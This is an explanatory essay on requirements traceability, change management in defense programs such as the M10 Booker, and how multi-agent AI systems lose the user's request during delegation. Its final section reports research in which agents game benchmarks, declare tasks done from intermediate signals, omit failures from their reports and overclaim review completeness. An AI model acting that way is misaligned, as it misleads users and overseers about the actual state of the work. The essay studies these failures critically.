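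Some companies manage without most of their traceability links. Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson (2022), in *When Traceability Goes Awry*, worked with a large telecommunications company whose testing looked more thorough than its product quality suggested. To find out why, they needed links between each business requirement and its tests, which the company did not have. They then tried using defect reports, which did name a requirement, but only about 10 percent named the code change that fixed the defect. Programmers were supposed to record such fixes in a standard form, but the researchers read 50 of these records and found that automatic tools had filled in most of them or programmers had used them for something else.

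The researchers gave up on their original study, but they report that the company, which had thousands of developers and millions of lines of code, kept its customers satisfied through other processes and the way it organised its teams. They suggest that the academic literature may have exaggerated the need for traceability.

The case also supports the opposite view. Test managers suspected that the team wrote "happy" test cases, which cover only expected conditions, and put off the thorough ones. There were no links from requirements to tests, so nobody could check. Fucci and colleagues still recommend keeping those links, and advise companies to be selective about others.

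### The price of a link

Researchers have complained about the expense and effort of traceability links much more often than they have measured them. *Toward Reference Models for Requirements Traceability* (Ramesh and Jarke, 2001) put the US Department of Defense's spending on traceability at about 4 percent of its information technology costs, often without adequate value in return. *A Case Study on Value-based Requirements Tracing* (Heindl and Biffl, 2005) found that varying the level of tracing detail according to each requirement's value and risk took about 35 percent of the effort of tracing everything fully.

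A rough calculation shows when full tracing might save more time than it takes. Suppose the rescue aircraft's software needs 10,000 links, and that making each one and keeping it current takes ten minutes over the life of the program, or about 1,670 hours in total. If an ordinary maintenance task takes two hours, the 24 percent saving from the experiment is about 29 minutes, so the links make up for that time after roughly 3,500 tasks. Software that stays in service for 30 years would reach that number with fewer than 120 tasks a year, but a prototype that the rescue service tries for one winter would never reach it. The calculation leaves out the mistakes that links prevent, which could matter far more than the time saved, and it assumes that somebody keeps the links current.

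### Recovering links with a language model

Language models could reduce the effort of traceability because they can propose links after the engineers have finished their work. Researchers call this trace link recovery. They judge a tool by its precision, the share of its proposed links that are correct, and its recall, the share of the true links it finds.

Many recent tools first select the code files whose wording is closest to the requirement, then ask a language model whether each file implements it. The first step can miss files that implement the requirement in different words. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) found that, on three public benchmark projects, this step, which kept 20 files for each requirement, retained only 59.5 percent of the true links on average. No model could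 recover the other links, because those files were never passed to it.

They therefore gave GPT-5 all of a project's code at once and told it to prefer false links to missed ones. In another version, one AI agent argued for linking files to the requirement, a second argued against, and a third decided. The table applies the average results to software with 10,000 true links, assuming that an engineer needs one minute to accept or reject each proposed link.

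| Method | Precision | Recall | True links found | False links proposed | Hours to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select 20 files, then judge each | 43.6% | 42.3% | 4,230 | 5,470 | 160 |
| One agent reads all the code | 17.8% | 80.9% | 8,090 | 37,360 | 760 |
| Two agents debate, a third decides | 24.5% | 71.0% | 7,100 | 21,880 | 480 |

Searching by hand could take much longer. In these benchmarks, true links make up about 1 to 5 percent of all possible pairs of a requirement and a file, so 10,000 links would be spread among 200,000 to a million pairs. Checking them all at a minute each would take at least 3,300 hours, although engineers who know the code would skip most of them.

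The results varied widely between projects. The debating agents found 83 percent of the links in a tourism program, whose requirements and code share much of their vocabulary, but only 50 percent in a program for controlling drones. All three projects are written in Java. Researchers have used them for years, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data.

Links to tests seem easier to recover. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) used models that were already old when it was published. The models reached 58 percent precision and 93 percent recall on links between use cases (step-by-step descriptions of how somebody uses a program) and test cases in a small medical system, compared with 40 and 82 percent on links from requirements to design in an aerospace project. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. In an early trial, asking whether a design element "directly"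 fulfils a requirement raised precision from 38 to 49 percent without lowering recall.

Company documents can be much harder to trace. In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding links in Japanese requirements documents, where nearly two-thirds of the links involved an image, such as a diagram or a picture of a table. A text-only method scored 0.114 on F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that could also read images scored 0.310. If its precision and recall were both 0.31, that version would find 31 of every 100 true links and propose 69 false ones.

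### Errors in a matrix of 10,000 links

Engineers can review the proposals to remove false links, but they also make mistakes, especially after several thousand decisions. If they wrongly rejected 5 percent of the true links the debating agents proposed and wrongly accepted 5 percent of the false ones, they would keep about 6,750 true links and 1,090 false ones. The finished matrix would have roughly 7,800 links, 14 percent of them wrong, and would lack about 3,250 true links.

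Whether missing links or false links matter more depends on how the team uses the matrix. Researchers usually favour recall because an engineer who suspects missing links has to search everything again, which makes sense when the engineer is about to change the code. But when the team uses the matrix to look for untested requirements, a false link is more dangerous. For example, a false link from the rescue aircraft's time on station to the speed test would hide that nobody had tested the time on station. A missing link usually does less harm, since it raises a false alarm that an engineer can clear up. Huang and colleagues let the user set a minimum confidence for proposed links, which removes false links along with some true ones.

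Models may be more useful for checking links that people have already made. *TVR* (Niu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a method on links between stakeholder and system requirements in real automotive documents. The method was right 98.87 percent of the time in judging whether a link was valid, and it recovered links with 85.50 percent correctness.

If 200 links in a matrix of 10,000 were wrong, and the checker erred equally often on good and bad links, it would flag 198 of the wrong links and 111 of the right ones. Engineers would then review 309 links instead of 10,000. But the checker confirms only that two requirements belong together, so it would approve the link between the calm-water sweep width and the rescue service's need.

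### Requirements that are hard to trace

Poorly written requirements also affect the recovery of traceability links, but some supposed defects improve it. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, checked 189 use cases from two of the same benchmark projects for 28 kinds of writing defect, then ran five recovery tools on them. Of the 16 defects common enough to analyse, 13 had at least a weak effect on accuracy.

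The last figure is less impressive than it seems, because an effect counted as weak if its 50 percent credible interval, the range with an even chance of containing the true value, excluded zero. A defect with no effect would pass that test about half the time, and each defect had four chances to pass, one for each measure of accuracy. In the clearer results, tools did worse when several use cases each described part of one function, and when the text contained long steps, negative statements or words such as "it" or "this" that refer back to something earlier.

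Tools did better when a use case described the software's internals, which textbooks advise against. They were also more precise on use cases that covered several functions, probably in part because a use case with 12 true links gives a tool more chances to be right than a use case with one.

This puts the first two views of how to protect a need in conflict. A tool can easily match a requirement for a 150-millimetre lens to a drawing of the lens, but a requirement for a 2-kilometre sweep width may not share any words with the drawing. A buyer who follows William Perry's advice and leaves out the design therefore makes the links harder to recover. Engineers could write the missing connection into the rationale, but then they would be doing work the tool was supposed to save them.

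### Outcomes that researchers have not measured

There is good evidence that people who maintain software work faster and make fewer mistakes when they have good traceability links. Traceability probably also reduces defects, though the evidence is correlational. Its effect on cost and schedule is unclear, because the survey of 148 projects didn't separate traceability from the rest of requirements work.

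Researchers have put most of their effort into making traceability links. Charalampidou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues, in *Empirical Studies on Software Traceability*, classified 155 studies published up to the end of 2016. Eighty proposed new ways to establish links, and 18 considered the cost of links. When researchers examined the effect on the software, they mostly looked at how easy it was to modify, understand or test, and how many errors it had. Whether the software met users' needs was not among the five most common subjects. The evidence is also less rigorous than the number of studies suggests, because about 12 percent of them misdescribed their method. Nine, for example, presented a proof of concept as a case study.

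Researchers don't appear to have measured whether a team with complete links is more likely to deliver what its users wanted, although this is the main reason for keeping links. They also don't seem to have tested, in a controlled experiment, links to the interviews and meetings behind a requirement, which Gotel and Finkelstein identified in 1994 as the weak point of traceability. Researchers could adapt Mäder and Egyed's design to study both questions by giving several teams the same small specification with a false assumption in it, such as a sensor range that holds only in calm water. Half would get links up to the original need and its rationale, and the other half would get only the specification and its tests. Users would then try the results, and the researchers would count how many teams had noticed the false assumption.

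## What happens when the need changes during a program

The programmers in Mäder and Egyed's experiment made small changes to software that already worked. In a program to build a weapon or a rescue aircraft, the need can change while several firms are still building to the old one. Some managers would then freeze the requirements until the first version is finished, because every change reopens contracts, discards work and delays delivery. Others would accept the expense and delay to avoid delivering something people no longer need.

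Both sides have to know what a change would cost and how it would help the users. Engineers find out through change impact analysis, which uses trace links to identify the requirements, parts and tests that a proposed change would affect.

### Twice as much sea

Suppose that in the fourth year of the rescue aircraft program, energy companies build wind farms far from the coast. The aircraft takes longer to reach these sites, so a person in the water may drift farther, and the area to search grows from 1,000 to 2,000 square kilometres. The rescue service writes a change request, a short document stating what should change, why, and who is asking.

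An engineer first calculates what happens if nobody does anything. The aircraft still sweeps an effective 1,500 square kilometres in three hours, so coverage falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and the chance of finding the person falls from 0.78 to 1 − exp(−0.75), or 0.53. Getting back to 0.75 requires a coverage of ln 4, about 1.39. At the same speed and sweep width, the time on station becomes

t = A ln 4 / (W v) = 2,000 × 1.39 / (2 × 250) ≈ 5.5 hours

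An engineer who follows the links upward from the fuel-system team's requirement, rather than only replacing "3 h" with "5.5 h", will see that the need includes a three-hour deadline. Of every 100 people, the modified aircraft would find 53 before the deadline and 22 after it, so the engineer has to go back to the rescue service. If wind-farm workers wear survival suits and can last six hours, the service can relax the deadline for them, and the longer flight solves the problem. If it can't, it needs a second aircraft, since two aircraft searching for three hours would find about 78 percent.

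Suppose the service accepts six hours. The engineer then follows the links down and lists the contracts and tests that the change affects.

| Who | Present commitment | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor | Sweep an effective 1,500 km² in 3 h | About 2,770 km² in 5.5 h |
| Fuel-system team | 3 h on station, at most 300 kg | 5.5 h on station, perhaps 550 kg |
| Airframe maker | 250 to 260 km/h with 400 kg of sensor and fuel system | The same speed with perhaps 650 kg |
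| Sensor contractor | Sweep width of 2 km | The same width, for nearly twice as long without a break |
| Testers | 3-hour endurance flight, and 88 trial searches taking about 160 h | 5.5-hour endurance flight, and about 310 h of searches |
| Radio supplier | Send a position to a lifeboat 50 km away | About 63 km |

The weights are based on the assumption that the tanks grow in proportion to the time on station. They are probably too high, because the tanks also hold fuel for the trip out and back. A heavier aircraft burns more fuel, though, which would partly offset this.

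If the search area is square, the distance between opposite corners grows from 45 to 63 kilometres, so a lifeboat at one corner could be outside the radio's 50-kilometre range. The trace links would not have led the engineer to this problem, because the parent of the radio requirement is the need to tell lifeboats where the person is, not the need to find the person. Somebody presumably chose 50 kilometres with the old search area in mind, and unless they recorded that in the rationale, the engineer has to think of it unaided. *Holistic change propagation and impact analysis in requirements management* (2021) distinguishes the local effects of a changed requirement from the effects that spread from it, and reports that no method then covered both for complex technical systems.

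Next, each firm estimates the cost and delay of the change, including finished work it would have to discard and tests it would have to repeat. The firms can quote high prices because the buyer can't easily take half-finished work elsewhere. A fixed-price contract doesn't help the buyer much. According to GAO's 2008 assessment of weapon programs, the government must pay the extra cost when it changes requirements after work has begun, whichever type of contract it signed.

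A change control board then approves the request, rejects it or postpones it to a later version. The board usually includes the buyer, the lead engineers and the people responsible for the budget and the tests. For the rescue aircraft, it might keep the three-hour tanks and station a second aircraft near the wind farms.

If the board approves the request, the engineers issue a new baseline that changes the requirements, rationales, tests and contracts together. If these changed separately, the fuel-system team could build 550-kilogram tanks for an airframe designed to the old limit. Programs often have to issue new baselines for their overall plans too. GAO found that 58 percent of 43 programs had reset their baseline at least once, and that the V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft had done so ten times.

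### How a change spreads from part to part

Bigger fuel tanks can affect the sensor even though neither part's requirement is the parent of the other's. The tanks might take up space the sensor needs, or force the airframe maker to move the sensor's mounting. Engineers therefore need a record of which parts affect each other. *Predicting change propagation in complex design* (Clarkson, Simons and Eckert, 2001) presents one developed from a case study at GKN Westland Helicopters.

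Their approach became known as the change prediction method. As the University of Cambridge describes it, engineers divide the product into components, record which ones depend on each other, and give each link two values: the likelihood that a change to the first component forces a change to the second, and the impact, or how much of the second component they would have to redo. They keep the values in a design structure matrix, a square table with the same components along the rows and columns. *Using a crossdomain product model to support engineering change management* explains the matrix with a simple example. A computer then combines the direct and indirect routes between each pair of components.

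A case with three parts can be done by hand. Suppose a change to the fuel system has a 0.3 likelihood of directly forcing a change to the sensor. It also has a 0.5 likelihood of forcing a change to the airframe, which in turn has a 0.4 likelihood of forcing a change to the sensor. The indirect route therefore has a likelihood of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the two routes are independent, the sensor escapes only if both fail to reach it:

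combined likelihood = 1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44

Adding 0.3 and 0.2 would double-count the cases in which both routes reach the sensor. If redesigning the sensor costs $4 million, the expected cost is $1.76 million, but counting only the direct link would give $1.2 million. The indirect route accounts for nearly a third of the total, and neither the fuel-system team nor the sensor contractor would see it from its own contract.

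The routes may not be independent. If the same heavy tank causes trouble along both, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the likelihood could be as low as 0.3. If they never occur together, it is 0.5. The board would probably make the same decision anywhere in that range.

The experts' estimates are a bigger worry. *Effect of Expert Data Variability in the Change Prediction Method* found that plausible variation in them significantly changed the order in which the method ranked the risks. A small change can do this in the small example. If the radio has a combined likelihood of 0.46, it ranks above the sensor, but if one expert raises the airframe-to-sensor figure from 0.4 to 0.5, the sensor rises to about 0.48 and ranks above the radio. A board should use the ranking to decide whom to consult before making a decision, not treat it as a measurement.

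Spare capacity, or design margin, can also stop a change from spreading. *Change propagation analysis for systems with design margins* extends this kind of analysis to such margins, using a hair dryer as its example. The rescue aircraft has a small margin because its contractors delivered a little more sweep width and speed than they promised. If the search area grew to about 1,160 square kilometres, the aircraft would still find three people in four without any change to its parts. A prime contractor who expects the need to grow might sensibly pay for more margin at the start, although it adds weight or cost to an aircraft that may never use it.

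### A hundred change requests a week

On a real program, the board has many requests to consider. Monica Giffin, Olivier de Weck and colleagues examined the records of a complex sensor system in *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems*. Over eight years, people on the program made 41,500 change requests, about 100 a week. If the board spent five minutes on each, it would meet for more than eight hours every week.

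The program implemented only 48.2 percent of the change requests. The researchers connected related requests into networks of parents, children and siblings, and mapped them to 46 areas of the system. The program accepted most of the changes proposed for some areas and rejected most of those proposed for others. Each area also received a score from −1 to +1. Areas near −1 absorb changes, and areas near +1 multiply them by setting off more changes elsewhere. The researchers recommend managing the multipliers most carefully. This score has an advantage over the change prediction method because it is based on actual changes rather than expert expectations, but engineers can calculate it only after many changes.

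They also found that changes came in waves and peaked late, although earlier work had predicted otherwise. The peak came from rework, when engineers joined the parts and found that they did not work together. Freezing requirements therefore cannot prevent all changes. Even if the rescue service kept the same need for eight years, the engineers would still have to change the design if the camera interfered with the radio.

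The data can't show how many requests came from a changed need. Giffin (2007) notes in the thesis behind the study, *Change propagation in large technical systems*, that some requests were not technical. The data also come from only one program, and the parts of a sensor system may be more tightly connected than those of a truck.

### What changed requirements cost

Supporters of freezing requirements can cite GAO's 2008 assessment. Of the 46 programs it surveyed, 63 percent had added, reduced or postponed requirements after system development began. Their research and development costs had grown by an average of 72 percent over the first estimates, compared with 11 percent for programs with unchanged requirements. The 72 percent excludes one cargo aircraft, the C-130J, which would raise the average to 210 percent.

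In 2011, GAO repeated the comparison using only key performance parameters and separated programs that had raised their requirements from those that had lowered them.

| Change to key requirements | Programs | Growth in research and development cost | Growth in development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced, postponed or deleted | 11 | 84% | 40% |
| Added or raised | 18 | 75% | 27% |
| None | 18 | 18% | 8% |

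Eight programs made both kinds of change, so they appear in both of the first two rows. The programs that reduced their requirements had the highest growth, even though asking for less should usually save money. GAO suggests that some programs already in trouble may have cut requirements to contain their costs, in which case the overrun would have caused the change.

Age could also explain some of the gap. Most of the programs that changed their requirements had started before 2005, so they had had more time both to change requirements and to overspend. Difficulty could explain even more. Suppose that half of all programs are difficult and overrun by 83 percent, the rest overrun by 10 percent, and changing requirements adds no cost. If nine in ten difficult programs change their requirements but only one in ten easy ones does, the programs with changes will average 76 percent cost growth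 and the others 17 percent. These averages almost exactly match what GAO found for programs with added requirements and programs with unchanged ones, but in this example freezing requirements would save no money.

Changing requirements adds cost, as the fuel tanks show, but GAO has evidence that difficulty and poor preparation matter too. In the 2008 assessment, research and development costs grew 44 percent more in programs that started with immature technology. In a later review, GAO found better results in programs with modest requirements and detailed systems engineering before development began. One of them, the first version of the Small Diameter Bomb, used mature technology and an existing design, and it met its cost and schedule estimates. Programs like that probably have less reason to change their requirements.

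Cost growth also doesn't measure what the money bought. If the rescue service adds rough water to the sensor requirement in the third year, the program's costs go up and it joins the group with bad results, although more people survive. A program that keeps its calm-water requirement looks well managed. GAO warned against rigid requirements in its 2025 assessment, and it doesn't conclude that buyers should freeze everything early.

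### A light tank that could not be dropped

The U.S. Army's M10 Booker is a useful case because the Army both changed and froze the program's requirements. The fullest account is Defense One's *The Army made a tank it doesn’t need and can’t use*, which relies largely on Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer.

In 2013 leaders of the 82nd Airborne Division, whose soldiers parachute into battle, asked for a new light tank like the retired M551 Sheridan, which weighed 16 tons. They wanted to drop it from a C-130 or the larger C-17. The team writing the requirements soon found that nothing with roughly the Sheridan's size and capability would fit in a C-130. The requirements that reached the first group of generals that September already differed from the division's July request, and Miller thinks the Army should have stopped there.

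The program continued. After the 2015 submission, the Army Requirements Oversight Council decided that the vehicle did not need to fit in a C-130 or be airdropped at all, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approved the change. The size problem explains why the Army gave up on the C-130, but Miller doesn't explain why it gave up on airdrops from the C-17.

Once the vehicle no longer had to be dropped by parachute, its designers could make it much heavier. It weighed 42 tons, more than two and a half times as much as the Sheridan. That was still far lighter than the 70-ton Abrams main battle tank, but Miller argues that infantry gain little from a lighter tank if it has to reach them the same way as a heavy one. The Army also kept part of the old mission, as DOT&E's *M10 Booker* includes "forced and early entry operations" among the intended uses. A C-17 that can't drop its tank has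 to land, so soldiers would first have to take an airfield without the tank's help.

According to Miller, the requirements were then frozen in 2016 with some older ones still included. The vehicle had to use a family of radios that the Army first fielded in 1990. The plan for 504 vehicles was hard to change because a 10 percent rise in program cost would have triggered a new review of the requirements.

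In 2018 the Army chose the bases that would receive the vehicle, including Fort Campbell in Kentucky, the home of the 101st Airborne Division, before it had finished reviewing whether the vehicle could move around them. As the division prepared for its first Bookers in 2024, its planners realised that eight of the post's 11 bridges would crack under the weight. The Air Force then changed its loading rules, so a C-17 could carry one Booker instead of two, and a battalion of 42 would need 42 flights instead of 21.

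The Army had the vehicle's weight and the bridges' load limits, which were all it needed to check the bridges. But nobody had written down the relevant domain assumption, that a vehicle for light infantry can drive where light infantry live. The Army traced the 2015 change down to the design and the contract, but never back up to the need. That would have meant asking the 82nd Airborne whether it still wanted the vehicle if it could not be airdropped, and then reviewing the bases, the aircraft and the mission again.

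Miller blames the process, in which any edit to the requirements meant starting again. That can't be the whole explanation, because people on the program had some chances to reconsider and did not take them. The Army edited the requirements in 2022 to state that the vehicle did not need to operate without a crew. And according to Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s M-10 Booker (Formerly Known as Mobile Protected Firepower [MPF]) System* (2025), the prototypes were built under the middle tier of acquisition, which exempts programs from the Pentagon's usual requirements process.

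On 1 May 2025 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll announced that he was cancelling the Booker. According to Task & Purpose, he said the Army had wanted a small, agile tank that it could airdrop and "got a heavy tank". He was judging it by a requirement the Army had dropped ten years earlier. In June the Army ended the production contract "for convenience", according to the U.S. Army's *Army to cease procurement of M10 Booker Combat Vehicles* (2025). This kind of termination lets a buyer end a contract for a product it no longer wants without accusing the contractor of breach.

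The Army told the Congressional Research Service that it had received 26 of the 38 vehicles then under contract. Driscoll had mentioned roughly 80, but the Army's written answer is probably the better source. Defenders of Driscoll's decision can point out that he stopped at a few dozen vehicles instead of buying 504.

### The case for the Booker

The Booker's builders could fairly say they had done what the Army asked. At the vehicle's dedication, Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman, who directed the Army's work on new combat vehicles, said it had been "delivered precisely as requested by the Army" (John, 2024, *Army takes delivery of first M10 Booker Combat Vehicle*). Doug Bush, then the Army's acquisition chief, called it a crucial part of the Army's transformation.

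They can also argue that the need had changed legitimately. By the time the Army looked for a manufacturer, it described the problem as infantry brigades having no protected vehicle with a gun that could destroy bunkers and light armour. That description did not include parachuting. The Army planned to give each brigade 14 vehicles, so 504 would equip 36 brigades, most of which do not parachute from aircraft. For a brigade that travels by ship or lands at an airfield, 42 tons may be a reasonable weight to accept in exchange for armour.

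This is the defenders' best argument, and it makes the 2015 decision look less foolish. But it doesn't justify the Army's plan to station the vehicle with the 82nd Airborne first and at a post whose bridges could not hold it. If the Army had really chosen a new need, it should have chosen users who had that need.

In January 2023 the test office, DOT&E, called the vehicle's progress towards effectiveness "satisfactory", though firing the main gun filled the turret with toxic fumes. DOT&E later reported that the Army had changed the design to reduce the fumes and improve the cooling. The Army finished its operational test with soldiers in early 2025, but it cancelled the program before DOT&E published a verdict on the vehicle.

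The Washington Times (2025) quotes two Marine officers who asked for the leftover Bookers because their own vehicles have too little protection and firepower. Patrick Donahoe, a retired Army general, agreed and suggested offering others to Taiwan. Carlton Haelig, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, blamed the shifting requirements but added that the battlefield had also become more dangerous for vehicles without a main battle tank's armour. If he is right, even a 16-ton tank that landed by parachute might have disappointed the 82nd Airborne.

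Thomas Balish, a retired colonel writing for AUSA, the Army's professional association, thinks the main fault was approving requirements years before anyone had a prototype, after which people took them for granted. His argument is a case against freezing requirements, and officials used the Booker to argue for ending the Pentagon's old requirements process. But the most damaging decision was to drop the airdrop requirement. If a rule had prevented that change, the program would probably have failed early and cheaply, since nobody could build the vehicle that the 82nd had described.

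The more useful rule is about who must agree to a change. A board can let engineers alter a tank's weight or a sensor's housing as long as the parent requirement is still met. When a change removes something the users asked for, the board should ask those users to agree before any contractor acts on it. Asking them in 2015 would have been slow, but much faster than building the vehicle.

According to Miller, General Randy George, the Army chief of staff, later began approving requirements for only 120 days, after which sponsors had to show that they could deliver what they had promised at a good price. This check would have exposed the impossible C-130 requirement in 2013, but the 2015 version would probably have passed because General Dynamics could build it.

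## How AI agents divide tasks and where the request gets lost

The Army needed about two years and the approval of two councils to remove the parachuting requirement from its request for a light tank. A group of AI agents can divide a request, do the work and report success within an hour, and often no person reads the instructions they pass to one another.

Like a prime contractor, the orchestrator splits the task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) describes this arrangement as standard for general-purpose systems.

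### What an orchestrator does

At each step, an orchestrator can do some of the work itself, delegate part of it, or finish. To delegate, it writes a brief, which serves as the subagent's specification. *AOrchestra* (2026) defines a subagent by its instructions, background information, tools and AI model. Each subagent does its work and sends back a report. The orchestrator combines the reports, checks them, then delegates again or answers the user.

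Developers divide work this way because AI models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. A subagent can read fifty web pages and return one paragraph. But the orchestrator can't see how the subagent reached its answer, and the subagent may know little about why the task was requested. *SearchSwarm* (2026) reports that subagents given only a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or recheck facts the main agent has already confirmed.

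Designs differ in how much of the original request they pass down. In *Hermes* (2026), a subagent never sees the original problem, only its assigned task. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), each lower orchestrator receives the original task and a description of the levels above it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, advises users to put six things in a brief: the exact question, the permitted sources, the permitted tools, the format of the answer, the success criteria, and when to stop. That is a good specification by NASA's standards except that it has no rationale. (Claude Code can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.)

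Claude Code allows three layers of delegation. Some systems delegate to larger teams, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites Kimi K2.6, whose developers report teams of up to 300 subagents. The same survey divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions and found no paper in its collection that explicitly trains the last one, when to stop. That decision matters most for the user, because an orchestrator should stop only when the work meets the user's need.

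### Two levels down from a request

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an orchestrator to "make checkout faster for customers". Nobody has timed checkout or its steps, but it takes 95 seconds on average: 70 for the customer to type in an address and card number, 15 for the bank to approve the payment, 6 for pages to load and 4 for the shop's server to respond.

The orchestrator can read the shop's code but can't watch its customers. It starts three subagents, one each for the server, the pages and the link to the bank, and tells the server agent to cut response time from 4 seconds to 3. The server agent finds that calculating a delivery price takes 1.2 seconds. It tells another agent to get the delivery-price benchmark, a script that times the calculation, below 0.4 seconds without breaking any existing test.

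That agent makes the server store each price, so that a second request for the same address gets an instant answer. The benchmark requests the same address a thousand times, so its average falls almost to zero, and the existing tests still pass. The server agent subtracts 1.2 seconds from 4 and reports 2.8 seconds. The orchestrator tells the owner that checkout is 30 percent faster. But nearly every real customer has a different address and still waits 1.2 seconds.

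| Level | Target | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Shop owner | Need: customers get through checkout sooner | Validation: time customers before and after |
| Server agent | Derived requirement: respond within 3 seconds | Verification: add up the timings of the parts |
| Delivery-price agent | Derived requirement: benchmark below 0.4 seconds | Verification: run the benchmark |

The agents did both verification checks, but nobody did the validation. The benchmark relied on a false domain assumption, that customers share addresses. The larger loss happened one level up, when the orchestrator didn't assign any agent to the 70 seconds of typing. Even if the new code had worked for every customer, it would have shortened checkout by only about 1 percent. No agent here tried to game the benchmark, though agents sometimes do.

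### What the failure studies found

The best-known study of failures in such systems is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they used a language model to sort 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: system design (including how tasks and roles are specified), coordination between agents, and checking.

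Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, reanalysed the data and reported how often each group appears.

| Group | Share of runs with such a failure |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 58.1% |
| Coordination | 53.3% |
| Checking | 55.2% |
| At least one of the three | 75.3% |

The shares add up to far more than 75 percent because a run that failed in one group usually failed in another too. Failing runs averaged 2.2 groups each, so the data don't support blaming one stage. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same groups for what it describes as its own agents' runs, but gives shares of all failures: 44 percent for system design, 32 for coordination and 24 for checking.

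Cemri and colleagues used older frameworks and models, so their percentages are now mostly of historical interest. They claimed more broadly that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). Studies from 2026 mostly support this claim, though many of them also used small or dated models.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents discussed one question instead of dividing it. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35 percent, but agents kept a wrong understanding of the question in 60 percent of the failures and only 8 percent of the successes. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents look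 up evidence cut the failure rate from about 75 percent to 36 percent on two sets of questions.

Two studies of software teams found failures closer to those in defense programs. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) sorted 1,440 failed checks by cause and found that agents usually delivered a working but incomplete system. Sometimes one agent broke an agreed interface, and another agent's correct work then scored nothing. *Loop Engineering* (2026) lists failures that recurred in long-running coding work. In one, the agent that did a job also declares it finished based on an intermediate signal. For example, it may treat a server's reply that it has accepted a request to install new software as proof that the software is running. In another, the reviewing agent shares the builder's premise and repeats its conclusion.

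*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that can't see each other's files. It checks claims such as "I fetched it" against the state of the computer and sorts the failures into 20 kinds. An orchestrator that reads only the agents' reports can't make that check. Even people find it hard to trace the fault afterwards. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that finding whether the division of the task, the worker or the handoff went wrong means reconstructing the whole record of the run.

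### Briefs that change the question

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested delegation more directly by giving four AI models lists of facts to find, such as the publication years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator had to pass each question to a subagent running the same model, and saw only the subagent's final answer.

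Both arrangements averaged 77 percent on facts from before the models' training data ended. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75 percent and the orchestrator scored 66 percent. When the orchestrator could choose whether to delegate, it scored 64 percent. GPT-5 had the largest drop, from 89 percent to 35 percent on recent economic growth figures.

Much of the damage came from details that the orchestrators added to their briefs. One user asked about a book called *The Calamity Club*, but the orchestrator told its subagent to find the release year of a film with that title, so the subagent could have followed the brief exactly and still not answered the user's question. In another case, a subagent couldn't open the World Bank's website and didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. One orchestrator received the right year for a novel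 but rejected it because it remembered a different one.

These models date from 2025, and a single agent can easily handle a list of five books. Delegation should help more when there is too much for one agent to read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) supports this with 1,200 controlled runs across six models. Requiring agents to use subagents raised the share of files they opened from 86.9 to 97.3 percent. But when a review was incomplete, the final report could still be misleading about that.

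### Code that passes its tests

A request can also get lost in a single step, when a test stands in for what somebody asked for. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, scores AI-written fixes by running automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who had written them.

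The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, which METR measured by showing them human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, of which they accepted only 68 percent. After the same adjustment, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

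Unlike maintainers, the software's users may not care about style if the bug is gone. But somebody has to change the code later, so its quality is part of the need even though the tests don't measure it. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of better work, since each had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier METR comparison, from 2025, is harder to generalise from because METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were also much larger, averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

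Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark. OpenAI audited the 138 of 500 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so faulty tests could explain much of the remaining gap. OpenAI also found that solutions had leaked into training data, which can raise scores without a gain in skill.

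METR found much less evidence of faulty tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI picked the problems where faulty tests were most likely, and a test that would reject some correct solutions may never be run on one.

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, such tests arise when a programmer writes them to confirm one particular change and the benchmark then applies them to every solution. The tests work like a design specification, as the 150-millimetre lens did when it excluded the radar.

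### Good engineering and a rejected paper

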